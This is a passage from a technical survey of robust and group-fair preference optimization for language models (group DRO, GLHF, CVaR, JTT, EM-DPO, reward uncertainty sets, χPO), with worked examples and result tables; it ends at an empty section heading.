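At $\beta=0.1$, MPO has the best minimum by 1.5 points, but equal mixing has the better mean, and every method in the table makes the model less helpful than it was before training. At $\beta=0.5$, MPO leads on both measures. MaxMin-RLHF used three public reward models, while the other two methods used policies trained by DPO, so the difference between MPO and MaxMin-RLHF may come partly from the rewards.

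### Neglected, hard and noisy groups

GR-DPO compares raw losses, so a group whose members disagree can look neglected even when the model fits it well. Suppose 95% of group A agrees on every pair, while group B splits 60/40. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.20 on A and 0.67 on B, because B's members disagree more and their individual choices are harder to predict. If the model fits B perfectly, B remains the worst group as long as A's loss is below 0.67. A's loss reaches that level when the model gives A's preferred response a probability of just over 51%, instead of the correct 95%. The worst-group loss is therefore the same whether the model has learned A's preferences completely or hardly at all. Meanwhile, the multiplicative updates shift nearly all the weight to B, even though the model already fits B perfectly.

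Rewards have a similar problem. Mukherjee and colleagues offer a lemma that the group with the lowest reward under the worst-case policy is the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most widely over responses. The lemma does not hold in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing any entropy. But it describes a real tendency when the rewards share a scale, because a group with weak or inconsistent preferences gains little from any policy and so often looks worst off.

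Random error in the estimates makes this worse, because the opponent picks the highest of many noisy numbers. If 20 groups have the same true loss and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate is on average about 0.09 above that loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of failure on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where the groups are bins of prompts rather than people. Ordinary training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which is unrelated to GR-DPO) solved 33.9% of problems in the worst bin on the first try. A basic version of group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weight became concentrated on about 12 bins. A version that smoothed the estimates over time spread its weight over about 24 bins and reached 39.6%.

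A more direct remedy is to judge each group against the best result it could have had. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this with an algorithm called GLHF (groupwise learning from human feedback). Each group's benchmark is the highest average value it could get from a lottery, which is a fixed set of probabilities over the candidate responses. The group's distortion is this benchmark divided by the average value the trained policy gives it. A group whose members disagree has a lower benchmark, so disagreement alone no longer makes it look neglected.

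GLHF also allows a person to belong to several groups. It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group, and it serves a user the weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison it updates every group that contains the user. Under a Bradley–Terry model of individual choices, the bound on distortion approaches

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

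in every group as the data grow, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The bound is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa=4$. It gets worse with more reliable choices because someone who always picks the better response never reveals how much better it is.

The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and the algorithm received one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. The six groups overlapped and were based on features such as age, expertise and having children. Average worst-group distortion was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning, which finds one lottery for everybody. The worst-off group got about 93% of its benchmark under GLHF and 78% under Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave a distortion of 1.12, so for this group, training on pooled preferences was worse than no training. In a second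 study, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to one question from the viewpoint of different personas, distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

These results are much better than the theory guarantees. The error bound for a group depends on how many of its members take part. With as many respondents as the coffee study had, the 95% bound exceeds its largest meaningful value for any group that makes up half the respondents or fewer. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than writing text.

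### Models that fit all their training data

Group weights stop mattering if the model can fit every example. When all the training losses are close to zero, so is the largest group average, and the ordinary model is already nearly optimal for the robust objective. Under the logistic loss, a pair with a large margin $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to its weight times $e^{-m}$. A margin increase of 2.3 therefore offsets a tenfold increase in weight, and a large network can easily achieve that.

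*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) makes the argument precise for linear classifiers that can separate the data. If the example weights converge during training, the loss on every example goes to zero and the classifier approaches the same boundary whatever the weights were, including the equal weights of ordinary average-loss training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM).

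Sagawa and colleagues found much the same in large networks. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in percent, after training to convergence and after stopping early, which prevents a perfect fit.

| Dataset | Ordinary, converged | Group DRO, converged | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
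| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On two of the three datasets, group DRO made almost no difference at convergence. Once the model could no longer fit all the training data, doing better on some groups meant doing worse on others, and the objective determined which groups did worse. Stopping early without group DRO left the small groups worse off on the two image datasets. A strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters worked as well as early stopping on images but did not help on MultiNLI. When both methods stopped early, average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower for group DRO than for ordinary training.

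How far this applies to preference training depends on the design. Fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data, well before the model fits it perfectly. But GR-DPO puts a group label in the prompt, which removes the contradictions between groups, so a large model trained for long enough could fit every group's pairs, and the group weights would then have little effect. In MaxMin-RLHF, a single policy has to serve groups whose rewards conflict, and this conflict remains however large the model is.

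### Which groups go on the list

In these experiments, a "group" was a country, a cluster of users, a quality such as humour, or a bin of mathematics problems. The algorithms treat all of these the same way, but protecting the worst-off country is a different aim from protecting the least humorous responses. Someone has to choose which groups to use, and that choice can reverse the result.

Suppose a model can answer with a full explanation or a short reply. Beginners value these at 1 and 0, and experts value them at 0.4 and 0.8. Beginners make up 10% of users in one region and 20% in the other. If the list of groups contains the two regions, the short reply is better on average in both, so the robust policy always gives it, and beginners get a value of 0. With the same users and preferences, but with beginners and experts listed as the groups, the robust policy gives the full explanation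 57% of the time, and both groups get an average value of 0.57.

Splitting a group can never lower the worst-group loss of a given policy, because the group's average loss lies between the averages of its parts. Splitting groups therefore makes the objective more cautious. If every preference pair is its own group, the objective is the largest loss on any single pair, which makes it vulnerable to bad labels. Merging groups makes the objective less cautious and can hide a badly served subgroup within a good average. Splitting people with identical tastes into separate groups leaves the objective unchanged. This is an advantage over weighting every group equally, which, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a perspective more influence just because someone has divided it in two.

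Wu and Bodhwani also warn that each further division leaves fewer people to estimate from. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 labellers would average about ten per combination. GLHF would need only 20 overlapping groups, one for each value. But guarantees for young people, rural people and women as separate groups don't extend to young rural women, who may be served badly even when all three larger groups do well.

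## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Many preference datasets do not record who the labellers were, and privacy rules can stop a developer from asking. Fairness researchers faced the same problem with classifiers and first solved it by protecting every group above a chosen size, whoever its members were.

### Covering every group of a given size

Suppose an unlabelled group makes up a share $a$ of the data. Let $P$ be the distribution of the whole dataset, $G$ the group's distribution and $R$ the distribution for everyone else:

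$$P=a\,G+(1-a)\,R.$$

Neither term can be negative, so $P(\xi)\ge a\,G(\xi)$ for every preference pair $\xi$, and therefore

$$\frac{G(\xi)}{P(\xi)}\le\frac1a.$$

No pair can be more than $1/a$ times as common in the group as in the whole dataset. The limit is 5 times for a group with 20% of the data and 100 times for a group with 1%. The CVaR set at level $a$ contains every distribution within this limit, so it contains $G$. The group's average loss therefore can't exceed the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of the data. Larger groups have a tighter limit, so the set contains them too.

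Conversely, any distribution $Q$ that respects the limit could be a group with share $a$, because $(P-aQ)/(1-a)$ is then a valid distribution for the remaining data. But the members of such a "group" need not have anything in common. They could be the most mislabelled 1% of pairs, or the most ambiguous 1%. Lowering CVaR's level to protect smaller groups therefore also puts more weight on noise. In the earlier example, where the 5% of pairs with the highest losses were mislabelled, lowering the level from 10% to 5% would raise their share of the weight from half to all of it. The guarantee for a real 1% group still holds, but it may mean only that the group does no worse than the mislabelled pairs.

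In preference data, unlike in many classification tasks, the input may not show which group an example belongs to. A photograph of a waterbird on land shows its group, so a classifier can learn to handle it differently. But two labellers can disagree about the same pair of responses, and a policy that doesn't know who is asking can set only one margin for that pair. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first response in every pair, with $p$ above one half. CVaR at level $a$ raises the dissenters' share of the weight from $1-p$ to $(1-p)/a$, up to a maximum of one half, where the best margin is zero. At $a=0.5$, an 80/20 split becomes 60/40. At $a=0.2$, which guards against every possible 20% group, a 95/5 split becomes 75/25 and a 90/10 split becomes a tie, so the policy would learn nothing from a nine-to-one majority.

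### When badly served users leave

Training on average loss can itself make small groups smaller. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on data from its current users. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and an average loss of $L_k$, its expected size in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(L_k)+b_k,$$

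where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number who join. A group with a high loss loses users, supplies less data for the next round and gets a worse model.

Even a service that starts out fair can become unfair as its model is retrained. In one of the paper's examples, half of the users want the model to output −1, half want +1, and a user's loss $L$ is the squared distance between the output and what they wanted. An output of 0 treats both groups equally. If a share $e^{-L}$ of each group stays each round, equal numbers join both groups, and the model is retrained, a small imbalance in group size grows by a factor of $3/e$, about 1.10, every round. With a fixed model the imbalance would shrink, because the newcomers are evenly split. Retraining moves the output towards the larger group, which then keeps a larger share of its members than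 the smaller group does.

Hashimoto and colleagues respond with a chi-squared set around the current data, large enough to contain every group with a share of at least $a$. Without the factor of one half used earlier, their radius is $(1/a-1)^2$, which is 16 for a 20% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. A radius of $1/a-1$ would be enough, because a density ratio that averages 1 and never exceeds $1/a$ has a mean square of at most $1/a$, and the divergence is that mean square minus 1. This reduces the radii to 4 and 99. Even these smaller sets are more exposed to single bad labels than CVaR is. Among 10,000 pairs, a radius of 4 lets the opponent give one pair about 200 times its usual weight, whereas CVaR at 20% limits the weight to 5 times the usual.

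In a simulation with two equally large groups, ordinary training was usually stable for about 300 rounds, then one group rapidly lost accuracy. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. The main experiment tested autocomplete on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. For each training method, the researchers built five simple next-word models from 366,361 tweets, with the African-American English share set between 10% and 90%. They then had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets with help from one of the models, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it.

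Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate repeated rounds. Robust training raised median satisfaction on the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slight falls for the majority dialect. No users left, and the researchers assigned the workers to a dialect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how real speakers would behave. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

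Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from the ones that have suffered discrimination. They also leave open whether any method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time. Zhai and colleagues later tried to answer that question by adding a filter to CVaR.

### Groups that features can describe

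Another way to keep noise out of the set is to restrict which groups can count. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second network, the adversary, alongside the classifier. It reads each example's features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ and outputs a score $f(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1, which becomes the weight

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

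The classifier minimizes the weighted loss and the adversary maximizes it. Two examples with the same features and label always get the same weight, so the adversary can only emphasize regions that its inputs and architecture can describe. The developer therefore chooses the uncertainty set by choosing the adversary's network. The formula also limits how far the weights can move, because each weight includes a constant 1 and the average weight is 2, so half of the total weight is always spread evenly over the training examples. Even if the adversary singles out a 1% group perfectly, that group gets 50.5% of the total weight, whereas group DRO could give it all of the weight.

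This restriction helps against random label errors. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, any broad region of the feature space contains about 5% errors, and giving the region more weight doesn't change that share. But Lahoti and colleagues' adversary also takes the label as input. A flexible network with both inputs could learn to find examples whose labels contradict their features, as flipped labels do. A linear adversary can't do this, because the label shifts its raw score by the same amount whatever the features are. The linear version worked best in their experiments, although they attribute this to the datasets being small.

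The table gives results on income prediction (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). The measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The DRO rows use Hashimoto and colleagues' method, with its settings tuned for the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 |
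| Adult | DRO | 0.899 | 0.869 |
| Adult | Adversarial weights | 0.907 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | Ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| LSAC | DRO | 0.709 | 0.683 |
| LSAC | Adversarial weights | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 |
| COMPAS | DRO | 0.699 | 0.616 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial weights | 0.743 | 0.658 |

Adversarial weighting beats DRO on every dataset, but its gains over ordinary training are small, and on COMPAS the worst-off group does worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels and to features that reveal little about group membership. A linear model given the features and label predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures are hard to compare without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the largest group in each dataset.

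They also flipped labels at random in the Adult data, with DRO set to protect groups of 20% or more. DRO and adversarial weighting performed about equally well until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's performance fell steeply. Adversarial weighting also got worse, so restricting the adversary reduces the damage from noise without removing it.

In preference training, an adversary that weighted examples using only the prompt could give more weight to medical questions or to prompts in a particular dialect, but it couldn't pick out the pairs that a labeller got wrong. It also wouldn't protect people who ask the same questions as everyone else but want different answers.

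### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses an even simpler signal. Its method, JTT, trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collects the training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated several times. JTT relies on the first model learning an easy shortcut, such as "water in the background means waterbird", so that its errors come mostly from groups where the shortcut fails. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments, the toxic comment dataset, has 16 overlapping groups.

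| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT closes about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy is lower than that of the best method for each dataset, by a mean of 4.2 points across datasets. On CelebA, average accuracy falls from 95.6% with ordinary training to 88.0% with JTT.

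The repeated examples are a surprisingly crude sample of the worst group. On Waterbirds, they include 87.5% of that group's images, but only 19% of the repeated examples belong to it. On MultiNLI, only 2% do. When Liu and colleagues replaced each repeated Waterbirds image with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular errors. CVaR changes its selection throughout training, and on Waterbirds the worst group's share of that selection varied between 1% and 10%. Updating JTT's list of errors during training too, every ten passes through the data, lowered its worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

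JTT still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ordinary models in the table, which they had tuned with group labels. On Waterbirds, though, just 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set.

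A fixed list of errors is riskier with preference data, because sincere disagreement also produces errors. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a good first model ranks that response higher, and the 20% of labels that favour the second response count as errors. Repeating those labels more than four times makes them outnumber the others, so the second model learns the minority's ordering. CVaR would move the model no further than a tie, because it recomputes the worst cases as the margin changes.

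### Learned weights on preference pairs

There is little evidence on whether any of these methods protects hidden groups of people in preference training. Several recent methods learn a weight for each preference pair, but their aim is to improve the data, not to find the worst case. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights while training a reward model, to deal with noisy labels and pairs of unequal value. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to turn a single preference score into a weight between 0 and 1. Like the loss, that score can't separate mistakes from minority preferences.

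*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a policy on weighted pairs in an inner step. Its outer step picks the weights that minimize the policy's loss on clean preferences, whereas an adversary would pick the weights that maximize loss. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the best weights recover the policy that DPO would learn from clean labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) similarly learns weights that tailor a reward model to a chosen target dataset. If a group is missing from the clean or target data, neither method's objective rewards giving it weight.

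Other results are evidence against emphasizing high-loss pairs at all. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) calls a pair difficult if a model trained on other data has a high loss on it. DPO performed poorly with such pairs across four models and two datasets, and the paper's alternative is to train on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that reward models became more accurate when trained on pairs with a large, consistent difference in reward. This finding held for three open models and extended to DPO. Both filters could remove the pairs on which a minority disagrees, and a gain in average accuracy would not reveal this.

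Most work on fairness in reward models assumes group labels. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data and then fine-tunes it on the minority's. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds constraints that make the model about equally accurate at ranking responses for each sensitive group. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights groups in supervised fine-tuning and leaves preference training for later work. It warns that preference datasets typically have fewer observations per group, so weighting every group risks amplifying noise.

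### Weighting prompts by the model's own failures

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers offers a cleaner test of weighting without group labels, because mislabelled examples are less of a concern. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* sorts prompts into bins by the model's recent record on each one, measured by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Prompts change bins as the model improves. Each bin's weight grows exponentially with a running average of its loss.

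The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of eight answers to a test problem was correct. Adversarial prompt weights raised this figure from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. A second method left the prompt weights alone and moved attempts between bins, keeping the average number of attempts per prompt the same. It reached 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, so the adversarial weights were no better overall than a different way of allocating the same compute. All figures come from each run's best checkpoint.

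It is also doubtful that the weights track the worst case. GRPO scores each response relative to the other responses to the same prompt, so the scores are all zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that the GRPO loss is therefore the same for complete failure and perfect success, and it sets its weights by each task's actual reward instead. The bin method uses the GRPO loss, and by its own definition of the bins, weight shifted towards prompts the model had solved 60% to 90% of the time, not towards those it almost always failed. Concentrating on problems the model can nearly solve may help it learn, but that is a different aim from protecting the worst-off group.

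### Inferring groups from people's choices

The closest counterpart to worst-group training without group labels infers the groups from how each labeller chooses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, call their version EM-DPO. It trains one policy for each of $K$ types of labeller. If $s_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that its policy gives to labeller $i$'s choice on comparison $j$, then the probability that the labeller belongs to type $k$ is

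$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l} s_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

Each type's policy then trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, and the two steps repeat. Suppose two types are equally common and a labeller has made two choices. The first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.7, and the second's gives each 0.4. The labeller then counts as 75% the first type and 25% the second, whereas the clustering in MaxMin-RLHF would assign the labeller entirely to the first. A final stage trains a single policy, with more weight on labellers whose likely type does worst under it compared with that type's own best policy. The uncertainty set thus consists of mixtures of the inferred types, so a type that the first stage misses gets no protection.

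Some data can't reveal the types at all. Suppose half the population has one set of tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite. Every comparison between two responses then splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish this divided population from an indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each person to choose among three responses can solve the problem, if the responses vary enough and the reward is linear in known features. For instance, if half the people value three responses at 2, 0 and −2 and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2, only 12% of people choose the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

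Linking answers from the same person also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward across types or, for most practical estimators, how much the types differ. Two labels known to come from one person are enough to estimate that difference. If half the people choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, a person asked twice would choose it both times in 41% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone chose at random.

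Shirali and colleagues tested the value of richer information by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on dialogues relabelled by three simulated types of labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO on 67.4%. When they kept only labels on which all three types agreed, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The experiment targeted the average across types, not the worst-off type, and it needed every type to judge every pair. An anonymous identifier that links each labeller's answers would be far easier to collect, and EM-DPO needs little more than that.

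## Sets of reward functions and the penalties they imply

The learned reward $\hat r$ in RLHF can be wrong even when the preference data are sound, especially on responses unlike those in the data. A set of reward functions deals with this error directly. Write the true reward as $\hat r-\Delta$, where $\Delta(x,y)$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, and let $\mathcal C$ contain every pattern of errors the developer considers possible. For a given policy, the worst case is

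$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\Omega(\pi),\qquad \Omega(\pi)=\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta].$$

The opponent has disappeared from the right-hand side, leaving the learned reward minus a penalty that depends only on the policy.

### From a penalty back to a set

The calculation also works in reverse. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use convex duality to find the set of rewards behind a given penalty. For a convex penalty $\Omega$, the set contains every $\Delta$ that satisfies

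$$\mathbb E_p[\Delta]\le\Omega(p)\quad\text{for every policy } p.$$

A change in this set can lower a policy's expected reward by at most the policy's penalty. At least one change lowers it by exactly that amount, because the convex function $\Omega$ has a tangent at $\pi$ that never rises above $\Omega$, and this tangent defines a permitted change.

For the penalty in ordinary RLHF, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the condition simplifies. The policy that loses most from a change $\Delta$, net of its penalty, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$, by the same formula that solves the RLHF problem. Its net loss is $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$. The set therefore contains every change with

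$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(x,y)/\beta}\big]\le 1\ \text{ for each prompt},\qquad\text{and the worst change is}\quad \Delta^\star=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Brekelmans and colleagues write the strength of the penalty as $1/\beta$, so their $\beta = 10$ corresponds to an RLHF coefficient of 0.1. A larger RLHF coefficient means a larger set of reward functions.

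Ordinary RLHF is therefore already a worst-case method, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. The opponent's worst change to the reward is to subtract the implied reward that DPO derives from the policy, which removes exactly what training appeared to gain.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their learned rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The worst-case change lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 0.62. Brekelmans and colleagues call this equality the indifference condition, and an optimal policy always satisfies it across every response it might give.

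The trained policy earns at least 0.62 under every reward in the KL set. This guarantees a level of reward, but not an improvement over the model before training. The reference policy earns 0.5 under the learned reward, but under the worst-case reward every response is worth 0.62, so the reference policy earns 0.62 too. The guarantee is also weaker than it appears because preference pairs don't determine the level of reward.

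The set also limits how far the opponent can lower the reward of a single response. If the response has probability $p$ under the reference policy, the limit is $\beta\log(1/p)$, which follows from applying the general condition to a policy that always gives that response. The same limit applies to the average cut across a family of similar responses with total probability $p$. At $\beta=0.05$, it is 0.35 for a one-in-a-thousand family and 1.04 for a one-in-a-billion family. If the reward model overrates a rare response or family by more than its limit, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply.

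### Six sets and their policies

Other sets imply different penalties, as the table shows. There, $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. Each row gives the penalty for a single prompt, assuming no further KL penalty.

| Set | What the opponent may do | Penalty | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]\le1$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the learned reward |
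| Chi-squared | $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta]+\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\Delta)\le0$ | $\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]$ | Multiplies each probability by a factor that grows linearly with the learned reward, and drops the worst responses |
| Total absolute error | $\sum_y\lvert\Delta(y)\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\max_y\pi(y\mid x)$ | Splits its probability equally among the few highest-scoring responses |
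| Reward ensemble | Use the lowest of $k$ rewards for each response | $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\min_i r_i]$ | Gives the response whose lowest score is highest |
| Parameter ellipsoid | $(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\hat\theta-\theta)\le\rho^2$ | $\rho\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ | Seeks gains on features that the data measured precisely |
| Average hidden cost | $\Delta\ge0$ and $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[\Delta]\le H$ | $H\max_y w(y)$ | Samples from the reference policy's top fraction of responses |

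An uncertainty set that bounds the total absolute error in the rewards is well defined but useless for text. Its penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the largest probability the policy gives any one response. With learned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the best policy gives the first two responses half the probability each, for a worst-case value of 0.8. Always giving the first response would guarantee only 0.7. But a language model spreads its probability over so many possible texts that the largest probability is often close to zero, and so is the penalty. The penalty also does not depend on the reference policy, so it is the same for an ordinary answer and a bizarre one given with equal probability.

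### Chi-squared preference optimization

A chi-squared penalty allows much larger errors on rare responses than a KL penalty does. The largest cut to the reward of a response with reference probability $p$ is $\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\frac1p-1\big)$. At $\beta=0.05$, this is 25 for a one-in-a-thousand response, about 70 times the KL limit. The divergence here compares two policies, whereas the chi-squared sets in earlier sections compared distributions over preference pairs.

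There is a statistical reason for preferring this distance. Suppose the reward model's error, measured on differences between responses, has a root-mean-square size of $e$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute size under a new policy is at most

$$e\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]}=e\,\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence therefore measures how far accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to the trained policy's responses. KL divergence does not, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that this is why RLHF and DPO overoptimize their rewards despite a KL penalty.

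Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(w^+)-\beta\phi(w^-)\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(w)=w+\log w.$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the factors for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO would use $\log w$ alone, and the added $w$ corresponds to the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and its reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy. The full method also clips the difference inside the sigmoid.

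If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under this combined penalty multiplies a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with about $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about 21 under the combined penalty and about 485 million under KL alone.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses. With their parameter $n$ set to 10, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, another response 40%, and two rare responses 5% each. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have 0. The dataset is small and happens to contain neither rare response, so the learned reward may be higher for the wrong one. In that case, at $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularized policy gives the zero-reward rare response 94% of the time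 and averages a true reward of 0.03. The χPO policy gives it 26% of the time and averages 0.36, while the reference policy averages 0.30.

A larger $\beta$ would fix DPO's problem in this small case, giving a reward of about 0.33 at $\beta=0.5$. But as the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer, DPO's error shrinks far more slowly than χPO's, even if each method uses its best $\beta$.

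The formal guarantee compares χPO with any other policy $\pi^\star$. The number of preference pairs needed to match $\pi^\star$ grows with the average of $\pi^\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $\pi^\star$, so matching a policy that the data cover well takes few pairs, even if the data cover other policies poorly. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The error bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, so the bound is better evidence of how the error scales than of its size. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind for general preferences, such as cyclic ones that a reward cannot represent.

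They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

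At the usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings better. Part of that tolerance comes from comparing the two at the same $\beta$, since χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's and so holds the policy closer to the reference. A developer who already tunes $\beta$ and stops training in time should expect a small gain from χPO, if any. The extra tolerance is more useful to a developer who can't check the true quality of the outputs.

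### Ensembles and ellipsoids

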